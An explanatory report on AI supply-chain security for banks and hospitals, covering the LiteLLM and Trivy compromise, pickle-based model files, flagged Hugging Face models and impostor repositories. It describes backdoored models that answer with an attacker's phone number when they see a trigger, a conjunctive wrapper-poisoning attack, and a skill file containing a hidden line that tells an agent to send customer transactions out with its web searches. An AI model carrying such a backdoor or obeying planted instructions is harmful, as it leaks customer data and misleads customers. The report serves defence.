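# Security Risks from AI Suppliers and Subcontractors in Regulated Sectors

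## AI supply chains and the firms that answer for them

An AI supply chain is the outside software, models, data, computing services and labour that an AI system depends on. Banks, insurers and hospitals rarely build these systems alone. They buy a product from one company, which rents a model from another, which rents machines from a third. An attacker who breaks into any of these companies may reach a bank's customers or a hospital's patients without touching the buyer's own network. The buyers are regulated firms that must follow a supervisor's rules on security and continuity, and they are responsible for the service even when another company runs it.

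### An invented bank and its suppliers

A mid-sized bank's phone app might include a chat assistant that a software vendor built and runs for the bank. When a customer in Lisbon asks why the bank declined her card, the vendor's program looks up her recent transactions in the bank's systems and adds shop names from a data company's feed. It combines this information with her question and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models and sells access to them. The provider downloaded its model file (the stored weights and settings of a trained model) from a public repository rather than training the model itself, and it runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company.

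The reply travels back the same way, and the vendor keeps a transcript. The vendor hires a labelling contractor, whose staff read a sample of transcripts and mark the bad replies so that the vendor can improve the assistant. A managed service provider, which the bank hired years before it considered an assistant, runs the bank's IT accounts, creating logins, resetting passwords and installing updates.

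| Layer | Who supplies it | What the supplier can reach or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The vendor, and the authors of the free code inside its product | The vendor holds a standing key to customers' transactions; the authors' code runs with the same rights as the vendor's program |
| Model files | The publisher of the model | No login at the bank, but the file shapes every reply |
| Data | The data company, and the sources of the model's training data | No login, but influence over what the model learned and what it reads |
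| Hosting | The inference provider and the cloud company | Prompts and replies in passing; the machines and disks underneath |
| Operations | The managed service provider | Administrator rights over the bank's accounts |
| Labour | The labelling contractor | Readable transcripts, and a say in which replies count as good |

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, in their contribution to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), divide the chain differently, into five layers: hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and user-facing applications. This list suits a study of markets, but it has no separate place for managed service providers or labelling contractors, which both hold assets an attacker would want.

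The software layer also extends far beyond the single vendor. A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program needs to run or be built, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the kind that a working AI system combines. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those through every further level of dependency gives 11,508 packages, and the whole comes to roughly 392 million lines of code.

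The bank's third parties are the companies it has contracts with, which in the example are the software vendor and the managed service provider. A fourth party is a supplier's own supplier, such as the inference provider, the data company or the labelling contractor, all of which deal with the vendor. The cloud company is one step further out. A subcontractor is a company that performs part of a service the firm bought from someone else, as the inference provider does. A volunteer who wrote some of the free code inside the assistant is not a subcontractor, because the volunteer sold and promised nothing, even though the code runs alongside the customers' data. If the cloud company also hosts the bank's website, it is both a direct and a distant supplier, and the bank may know only about the website hosting.

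An entry point is the component, account or connection through which an attacker first gets in. It can be far from the attacker's target. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. The vendor's program has a credential for the bank's transaction records, and the managed service provider's technicians have credentials that give much greater access. Anyone who steals a credential can use it as its owner would, so poor security at any company that holds one can expose the bank's records.

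### Three kinds of harm

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies the security problems that developers report on Hugging Face and GitHub, two large sites for sharing models and code. It defines a security issue as any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the bank, these issues would be stolen data, corrupted outputs and lost service.

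Suppose an attacker tricks one of the vendor's employees into giving up a password, then searches the vendor's systems and finds the token the assistant uses to read transactions. Over a weekend, the attacker uses the token to copy the records of 200,000 customers. In the bank's own logs, the theft looks like the assistant's normal transaction lookups, but more frequent than usual.

An attacker can corrupt the assistant's outputs without stealing anything, by replacing the model file in the public repository with a copy that contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. If the inference provider downloads that copy, the assistant answers normally until a customer writes "stolen card", and then its reply includes a telephone number that belongs to the attacker.

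An AI service can fail even when no data is stolen. For example, criminals might encrypt an inference provider's machines and demand a ransom. A bank that relies on the provider for its customer assistant, and has moved half its call-centre staff to other work, would then have a queue of people with blocked cards. Other banks that use the provider would have the same problem. A burst pipe in the data centre would affect customers in the same way, so continuity rules cover accidents as well as attacks.

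### How AI differs from ordinary outsourcing

Most of this would apply to any outsourced software. A payroll company, for example, also keeps sensitive records and can lose its servers. AI adds further difficulties, and the most awkward one comes from the model file.

Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as program code and configuration files, from trained artifacts, such as model files. A person can work out what a symbolic artifact does by reading it, but a trained artifact's behaviour depends on learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. An engineer who compares two versions of a program sees which lines changed, while comparing two model files shows a great many different numbers but not which replies will differ. The usual integrity check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to confirm that the provider received exactly the file the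 publisher released. The provider still cannot confirm that the publisher made the file as described, because nobody can repeat the training and get an identical file to compare.

No bank is going to read 392 million lines of code either, but a flaw in code has a location, and once somebody finds it, somebody can usually repair it. Flaws in models and data often have no such repair. Nguyen and colleagues gathered 312,868 security discussions, analysed a sample of 753 posts by hand and sorted them into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. They found few fixes for problems in models and data, and many of those were indirect. Forum posts record only what developers chose to write down, so the study is better evidence of what working developers struggle with than of how often attacks occur. A buyer can still test a model by asking it a few thousand questions, which catches common faults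 but can easily miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger.

Suppliers also change models remotely. When the inference provider replaces the model behind its service, the bank installs nothing and may notice nothing. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that companies which serve models over the internet can change them unilaterally, and that AI systems tend to degrade silently where other software would crash. They cite an early and much-quoted case in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The model that a bank's risk committee approved in January may not be the one answering customers in June, and anyone who gains control of the provider's update process gains some control over every assistant that depends on it. Ordinary online software is also updated remotely, but a broken payment page usually shows an error,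 while a worse or altered model keeps producing fluent replies.

The assistant also creates new copies of customer data. Before the bank had it, the Lisbon transaction was in the bank's database and perhaps a backup. Now it is also in the prompt, the inference provider's log, the vendor's transcript and, if the sample includes it, on a screen at the labelling contractor. This is normal practice. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that record requests, outputs, retrieved documents and tool calls, then feed those records back into training and testing. The copies are also more sensitive because customers mention things in a chat that no form asked for, such as a divorce, an illness or occasionally a password. The bank's old inventory of databases will not list any of these new stores unless someone adds them.

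### How much of the AI comes from outside

The newest figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the share at a third, up from 17% in 2022.

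Third parties supply a larger share of the systems that firms class as highly material than of AI systems overall, and that share has grown faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53%. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that only about 7% of all reported systems now carry that rating, down from 16% two years earlier, although their absolute number rose. Since both the number and the third-party share rose, the surveyed firms now get more of their most important AI from suppliers than the earlier respondents did. It is hard to tell how much of the rise is real growth, because the regulators warned that the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, and ten firms account for 43% of all the systems.

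A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, published in April 2026, found that 63% of participating financial firms run internal workflows on external foundation models. This is compatible with the British figure of 39%, which is a share of systems rather than firms. The British figure may also understate dependence, because a bank that writes its own program around an external model might report it as in-house work. The Cambridge sample has more fintechs (203) than traditional institutions (149), and fintechs use external models somewhat more. Of the fintechs that answered, 85% used OpenAI's models, compared with 64% of the traditional institutions.

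An assistant like the invented bank's is a common project. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of financial firms had AI-powered customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, making it the leading customer-facing use. British firms seem more cautious about letting software talk to customers. DIGIT reports that 16% of respondents to the full survey used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them or planned to.

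Many of these chains also run through the same few companies. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the British survey, so two banks with different vendors may well depend on the same provider's machines.

The best recent count for health care is older and narrower. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, used a 2024 American Hospital Association survey in which 2,080 non-federal acute care hospitals gave usable answers about predictive AI, meaning models that estimate, for example, which inpatients are likely to get worse. That year, 80% of hospitals used predictive AI from the company that supplies their electronic health records, 52% used AI from other third parties and 50% used models they had developed themselves. The shares overlap because some hospitals used more than one source. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of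 EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that 90% of the leading records company's customers used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. None of these figures covers the generative tools that have since spread through hospitals, such as programs that draft doctors' notes.

### What regulation adds

A bank or hospital that outsources work to an AI supplier must still keep customers' affairs or patients' records confidential, and keep payments or treatment going if the supplier fails. In Britain, Wraight notes, financial firms remain responsible for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency planning, even though the Treasury has designated four large cloud companies for direct oversight by the regulators.

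The hypothetical bank is therefore accountable for a supply chain in which it can see perhaps only the first link. The vendor will fill in the bank's security questionnaire, but the bank has only the vendor's word about the inference provider and may know nothing about where the model file came from. Real firms report much the same. In the British survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. After talking to around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for them to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

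Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should carry the responsibility. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, regulators most often placed it primarily on the regulated firm (38%). Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed; both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. These opinions do not change a bank's present duties, but they suggest that many banks and vendors would start arguing about blame only after a breach. Vendors were also the least worried about critical third-party risk, with 23% naming it as a concern, compared with 43% of regulators.

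## Malicious code in software packages, build tools and agent add-ons

The vendor that built the invented bank's assistant wrote only a small part of its code. Its programmers installed the rest as packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can upload code. An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package can have it running inside many companies the same day, because most installation is automated and hardly anyone reads the installed code.

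### How a package reaches a live system

Suppose a programmer at the vendor wants the assistant to switch between language models. She adds LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to more than 100 models, to the project's list of requirements as "litellm". She can name an exact version, set a minimum or leave the version open. An installer, usually pip, reads the list and installs the newest version that fits. It then installs the packages LiteLLM requires, the packages those require, and so on. She may never learn the names of these indirect dependencies.

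From then on the process is automatic. Each time someone changes the assistant's code, a build server starts a clean machine, installs every package, runs tests and security scans, and sends the finished program to the machines that serve the bank's customers. This series of steps, called a pipeline, needs credentials for the code repository, the cloud account and perhaps the model provider. A package that runs during the build can often read those credentials.

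The simplest attack is to upload a new package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for typing errors. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, and that people create 700 to 800 projects there every day. Compromising a package that companies already use takes more work. The attacker has to steal the publisher's upload token, change the source code or corrupt a tool that runs during the build. Nguyen and colleagues cite Ultralytics, an AI package. Attackers exploited a template injection flaw to publish versions of it with hidden cryptocurrency miners. Such attacks can also spread, since developers who install a compromised package often publish packages of their own, which attackers can then compromise with the developers' stolen tokens.

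### The attack on LiteLLM

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in every build. In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured script in Trivy's pipeline and stole a powerful access token. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attacker was an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some access remained.

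On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access. Many projects run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub and refer to the add-on by a version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with sufficient rights can move a tag to different code. The group pointed 76 of the add-on's 77 tags at malicious code, as Akamai (2026) reports, and within minutes also published a malicious version of the scanner itself.

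LiteLLM's build pipeline installed Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two other mistakes. Every build step shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases as plain variables. Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token.

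At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed by 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. CloudSEK (2026), a threat intelligence firm, wrote that the poisoned build published both versions, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the pipeline. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts cover different stages of one attack chain. The evidence better supports a direct upload. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found no matching release for either version in LiteLLM's public code, and the official Python advisory also describes a stolen token followed by an upload. How the attackers published the versions affects which defences would have worked.

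The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the code, even if no program used it. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which open remote machines) and keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that included LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project.

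A bug in the malicious code exposed the attack. The startup file launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and the processes multiplied until machines crashed. Engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the code might have kept collecting keys for much longer.

Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM only because LiteLLM depended on Trivy. But LiteLLM was unusually valuable to the attackers because a program that sits between an application and many model providers holds keys to all of them, often alongside cloud credentials.

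### How long the packages were available

Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM releases were available on PyPI. LiteLLM's notice gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's total of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the figure to use, because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

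PyPI's other figures support the longer window of two and a half hours. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the packages were already gone according to LiteLLM. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, whereas all versions of LiteLLM together normally reach about 1,700. Over two and a half hours, it would be about 780 a minute, a little under half of normal traffic. That is plausible if the other half of LiteLLM's users had locked their installations to a specific version.

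FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes it examined, so perhaps 60% came later. A company that searched its logs for only the first 40 minutes could easily have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected. LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect was safer than its estimate.

Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. One participant in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* points out that mirror sites download every package automatically, sometimes repeatedly. Build servers also download packages automatically, and a single busy company can account for hundreds of downloads.

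### Who lost credentials

Mercor is the best-known company to confirm that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, so its role is roughly that of the labelling contractor in the bank's supply chain. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected and said it had contained the incident.

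It is less clear what the attackers took from Mercor. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, claimed up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported a smaller claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang, and nobody has shown publicly how Lapsus$ got the data. It may have used stolen keys passed on by TeamPCP, which had announced that it wanted extortion gangs as partners.

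Most coverage of the wider damage repeats CloudSEK's figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. CloudSEK obtained files that the attackers had captured, then published a searchable list of the organisations in them. Its report described 434,000 pipelines as "potentially exposed", but it later told The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and acts of data theft, and that it had not worked out how many distinct pipelines they came from. By then, others had repeated the error. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, states as fact that the attack affected 434,000 pipelines.

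The number of organisations is better supported. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock separately obtained an archive of 433,909 files and tied 118,829 records of build runs to 2,488 company domains. Many other files held working passwords but nothing to identify their owner, so the list of domains probably misses some victims. An organisation is listed because files from its systems appear to be in the archive, which does not show that anyone has used the credentials.

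Most of these organisations are on the list because of Trivy. SOCRadar examined dated records for 2,188 of them and found that 2,085 (95%) appear before 24 March, before anyone could have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. A company that never used LiteLLM could therefore still have been affected.

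CloudSEK's high-confidence matches include large financial firms such as the London Stock Exchange Group, the reinsurer Munich Re, S&P Global and Krungthai Bank in Thailand. CloudSEK counted 614 secrets for the Thai bank and 1,218 for S&P Global, but these totals are a poor measure of severity because a single log can contain hundreds. SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 secrets in six files. Outside finance, the EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

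Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP hackers, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026. The men face a combined 14 charges (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) after an investigation that also involved the FBI (transcript in ramimac.me, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Police estimate that the attacks affected more than 1,000 organisations and over 500,000 credentials (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*). The younger man told KrebsOnSecurity in July that he had left the group just before the LiteLLM attack, so it remains unclear who carried it out.

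Despite the arrests, a key copied in March still works unless its owner has replaced it. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen keys long after the theft, and SOCRadar found a broker offering the data on Telegram.

### Which defences would have worked

LiteLLM also distributes its program as a Docker image, a ready-to-run copy that includes its dependencies. Customers who used the official image were not affected. According to LiteLLM, the image pins each dependency to one exact version and did not rely on the two malicious packages. A company that built its own image that day and let pip choose the version did not have this protection.

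Luck may also have helped. Dholakia and Jaff write that the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same exposed environment as the PyPI token. If the attackers had used them to publish a malicious image under the official name, the pinned versions in the genuine image would not have protected anyone who downloaded the malicious one.

For the attack to succeed, the malicious scanner had to enter LiteLLM's build, the stolen token had to work, and customers had to install the result.

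| Defence | Scanner enters the build | Stolen token publishes a release | Customers install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Hash checks | Stop it if the hash predates the attack | No effect | Stop it if the hash predates the attack |
| Three-day delay | Probably stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | No effect | Stop this upload | No effect |
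| Signed build records | Little help | No effect | Stop it if the installer insists on them |

Pinning would have stopped the attack at two points, but few projects used it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. The largest group, 1,388 packages, set a minimum version but no maximum. A company can protect its own application with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. The lock file does not protect people who install a library the company publishes, because their installers select versions again.

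Attackers can move a version tag to different code, as they did with Trivy's GitHub add-on. Projects that specified a version received malicious code, while those that specified the code's hash kept the clean copy, because different code has a different hash. GitGuardian found that 474 of 30,353 sampled repositories ran the malicious add-on on 19 and 20 March (figures summarised by daily.dev, 2026).

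A hash check cannot detect malicious code if the attacker supplied the hash. The file list inside LiteLLM 1.82.8 included the malicious startup file with its correct hash, because the attackers had made the package. The check is useful only against a hash that someone recorded earlier from a copy they had reason to trust.

Waiting to install new releases takes less effort than either. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore any release less than three days old. The LiteLLM attack lasted far less than three days, so this delay would have avoided it. It would probably have kept the bad scanner out of LiteLLM's build as well. GitHub added a three-day delay to Dependabot, its automatic update tool, in late July. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the tool exempts them, as Dependabot does by default. Waiting also relies partly on other people installing releases sooner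 and reporting problems. PyPI acted on LiteLLM after 13 user reports, and some of those users had presumably just installed it. If everybody waited three days, discovery would depend much more on the researchers who scan new uploads.

Short-lived tokens address the theft in LiteLLM's pipeline. An ordinary PyPI token works until someone cancels it. With PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, the registry gives an approved build process a token that soon expires. FutureSearch writes that this would have prevented the attack. It would have prevented this upload, but malicious code inside the publishing step could still use the token before it expired. LiteLLM therefore needs both Trusted Publishers and the separation of its scans from its publishing, and it has since adopted both.

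A signed build record identifies the source code and build process that produced a file, and has a cryptographic signature that outsiders can check. The uploads of 24 March could not have carried a genuine record from LiteLLM's pipeline, so an installer would have rejected them if it required a record, but not if it treated the record as optional. Signed build records would have done little against the malicious Trivy release, because the attackers built it with Trivy's own release process and a record of that build would have been accurate.

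None of these measures protects credentials that have already been stolen. Any affected firm had to replace every key that the infected machine could read, including keys unrelated to AI.

### Connectors and skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching a database or editing files. It does this through connectors, which are small programs that link it to outside tools. Connectors often follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Users can also give an agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that it loads when a task requires them. People share connectors and skills on public sites, much as they share software packages.

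Connectors bring their own dependencies, which is one way the LiteLLM malware reached developers' machines. In one case, a user opened the AI code editor Cursor, which started a connector that required LiteLLM, and the installer selected version 1.82.8 without the user having asked for LiteLLM.

GitGuardian found 1,705 packages on PyPI that could have pulled in the malicious version of LiteLLM, including DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models that has about 5 million downloads a month. SOCRadar also lists the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands among such packages. FutureSearch used a different method from GitGuardian and counted 2,054 packages. Neither count includes connectors installed from outside PyPI.

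Editor extensions carry a similar risk. KrebsOnSecurity reports that in May, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories after a GitHub developer installed a poisoned extension.

Connectors and skills also allow an attack that involves no malicious code. The model reads a skill's instructions and a connector's description of its tools, and it may follow any instructions it finds there. Suppose the bank's vendor installs a skill for summarising complaints, and the skill's second page contains a line instructing the agent to attach the customer's last ten transactions to every web search. A scanner that looks for suspicious programs would find only an ordinary text file. Some software looks for hostile instructions, but it is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues found reports from developers that simple misspellings got past one such detector.

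Pinning and delaying updates still work here. The vendor can keep its own copy of a skill, have someone read it, and refuse updates until someone has read those too. A signature helps less because it identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether the instructions are safe.

### What developers report

Attacks like TeamPCP's make up a small part of the security discussions among developers of AI projects. Nguyen and colleagues started with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one "like", followed their links to GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. A search for words such as "vulnerability" identified only about 1% of them, so the researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise the rest, which raised the share to 14%. They then checked a random sample, discarded the 13% that were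 false alarms, and sorted the remaining 753 posts by hand. One post could contain several problems or proposed fixes.

| Area | Problems recorded | Fixes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The most common problem, appearing in about 35% of posts, was incompatibility, such as a file or package that did not work with the rest of the system. Incompatibility can cause a crash that interrupts service, though many security specialists would call it a nuisance rather than a threat. Dependency problems appeared in 24% of posts, and unsafe model files accounted for 85 of the recorded problems. One researcher did the initial categorization and a second reviewed the scheme. Another team might draw the categories somewhat differently, but the gap between software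 and data is too large to be explained by that choice.

Public vulnerability databases would have shown very little of this. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions linked to an official vulnerability number. Many banks check their vendors' software against those databases, but this can find only the small fraction of problems that somebody has formally reported.

The most frequent complaint about dependencies was outdated packages with known flaws. The usual remedy was to upgrade, remove or replace them, which conflicts with pinning and delaying updates, because both keep old packages in place for longer. A vendor that pinned everything two years ago and never updated would have been unaffected in March 2026, but would still be running packages with every flaw found since they were pinned. When the bank asks whether its vendor pins its dependencies, it should also ask who decides when to update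 the pinned versions and how quickly that person can act when a fix is urgent.

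## Models and datasets that carry attacks

The invented bank's inference provider took its model file from a public repository. That file could harm the bank in two ways. It could contain ordinary malicious code that runs when the provider loads the file, as the code in the poisoned LiteLLM packages ran on installation. Or it could load normally and contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. Engineers know how to prevent the loading attack, though many projects don't do so, but there is no dependable test for trained misbehaviour.

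### Files that run code when they load

Although a trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, many model files can carry an attack because they use pickle, a Python feature that saves whatever a program holds in memory so that another program can restore it later. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and these steps can include calling a function with arguments that the file supplies. Python needs such calls to rebuild complicated objects, but whoever writes the file chooses the function, and it can be one that runs any command on the machine.

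PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building and running models, relies on pickle to save and load them. If the provider downloads and loads a malicious pickle file, the commands in it run with the same rights as the provider's own program, before anyone has asked the model a question. They might copy the provider's cloud keys to an outside server and then restore a working model, so that the engineer who loaded it sees nothing wrong. A bank that ran the model on its own machines would take the same risk.

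Some formats store only numbers. In the best-known one, safetensors, a file begins with a short index that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no way to express a function call, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loading program to run code.

Developers who still need pickle files can use PyTorch's weights_only setting, which blocks all but a short list of harmless operations when a file is loaded. Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, has an option called trust_remote_code that runs Python code from a model's repository on the user's machine. Turning it on removes most of the protection of a safe file format, because a malicious repository can put its attack in that code instead.

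### Flagged models in public code

Security firms scan public models for these hazards and publish warnings. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), who also sorted developers' security discussions, measured what happens after a warning. They used a database kept by the security firm Protect AI, which had scanned 1.4 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with a security flag. For each flagged model, the researchers searched GitHub for its exact name, traced the models developers had derived from it, and looked for public demonstration apps that used it.

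The study found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in at least one project. Their names appeared in 21,313 places in the code of 5,040 repositories and in 1,239 of the demonstration apps. Developers had also built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones.

One of the most popular flagged models is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small classifier that labels text as positive or negative. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and 449 repositories refer to it. The flag concerns its use of the pickle file format. Only four of the 24 models derived from it have moved to safetensors.

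A scanner flags a model when it finds something that could run code or behave unsafely, whether or not anyone put it there to attack people. The most-referenced model on the list is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for its own automated tests. The list also includes YOLO11, an image model under the name of its developer, Ultralytics. Neither looks like the work of an attacker. A model without a flag may still be malicious, because researchers have built malicious pickle files that current scanners miss.

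When Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers use the models, they excluded test files and anything not written in Python, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, about 16% of the original 5,040 repositories. Many of the other mentions are presumably in tests, lists and documentation, where nobody loads the model to serve customers. But a search for exact names misses models that a program loads from a settings file or an outside download, and the researchers think their totals are probably too low.

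The researchers turned each file in the 817 repositories into a graph of how the model's name travels through the program, then used software to find the most common structures, which gave 195 distinct patterns. In some, the name goes directly into a loading function. In others, it first passes through variables or helper functions, or the program checks a condition to decide which model to load or whether a copy is already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or integrity, such as comparing a hash or verifying a signature.

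This is good evidence that such checks are rare in public code, but it does not show that nobody makes them, because a search for the most common structures would miss a precaution that only a few careful projects take. A bank might also keep an internal store of approved models, and the code that loads them would not show this.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the projects load the models in a way that exposes them to the flagged weakness. They identified 554 relevant loading steps for the most common toolkits, and 553 matched the weakness. In 272 cases, the developer had used a loading function that the researchers class as having no safeguard against pickle attacks. In 261, the developer had left out or turned off the function's safeguard. The remaining 20 involved unsafe operations in two other toolkits.

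Leaving a safeguard out is not always dangerous. PyTorch has applied its restriction by default since version 2.6, released in early 2025, so some of those 261 steps would be safe with an up-to-date version. The 48 cases in which developers had switched on trust_remote_code are harder to excuse.

Developers get less help with models than with software packages. They often get an automatic warning when a project depends on a package with a known flaw, and they can use a lock file to tie each package to a hash. They get no comparable warning when a program loads a flagged model. Hugging Face recommends that users pin a model to one exact revision and read any code that comes with it, but nothing enforces this. A program that specifies only the model's name may later load a different file, just as an unpinned requirement let in the malicious version of LiteLLM.

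### Impostors and tampered packaging

A model repository is a folder that contains the model's weights, usually a description and some settings, and often one or two scripts.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The vendor in the bank's supply chain would have good reason to use such a model to clean transcripts before the labelling contractor reads them. On 7 May researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious copy under another publisher's name (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The copy repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows machines. The publisher instructed users to copy the repository and run a start-up file, according to The Hacker News (2026). The safetensors format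 would not have protected the victims, because the malicious code was in a script that they ran themselves.

The repository was among the most popular on the site at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but that both figures were almost certainly inflated. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims. The apparent inflation also shows how easily an attacker can fake popularity, which many developers treat as a sign that a model is safe.

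An attacker can also leave a genuine model alone and alter the text files around it. Most AI products run the model inside a small program, called a wrapper, that builds the prompt from a template, tidies up the reply and reads its options from a settings file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built a wrapper and a settings file that change the model's replies only when the two belong together. The wrapper contains an innocuous-looking marker. The settings file contains two fingerprints, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. If both match, the wrapper alters the model's finished reply, for instance by adding a line at the top.

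The experiment covered fifteen open and closed models and compared this attack with simpler versions that had the trigger in only one file. A reviewer could easily spot those by reading that file. In the combined version, each file looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer has to consider both together.

A tampered wrapper could make the bank's assistant add the attacker's telephone number to every reply about a stolen card, while the model file still matched the hash its publisher announced. But the secret key is in neither of the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the assistant runs. A dishonest supplier who also sets up the system could do that. An outsider who only uploads files to a public site can't count on it, but might still try a cruder change and hope that nobody reads the wrapper.

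### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Datasets can carry working attacks too. In July 2026, an intruder used one to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's servers processed a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses: a feature that let a dataset supply its own loading program, and a template injection flaw in a dataset's configuration. Attackers had used the same type of flaw against Ultralytics.

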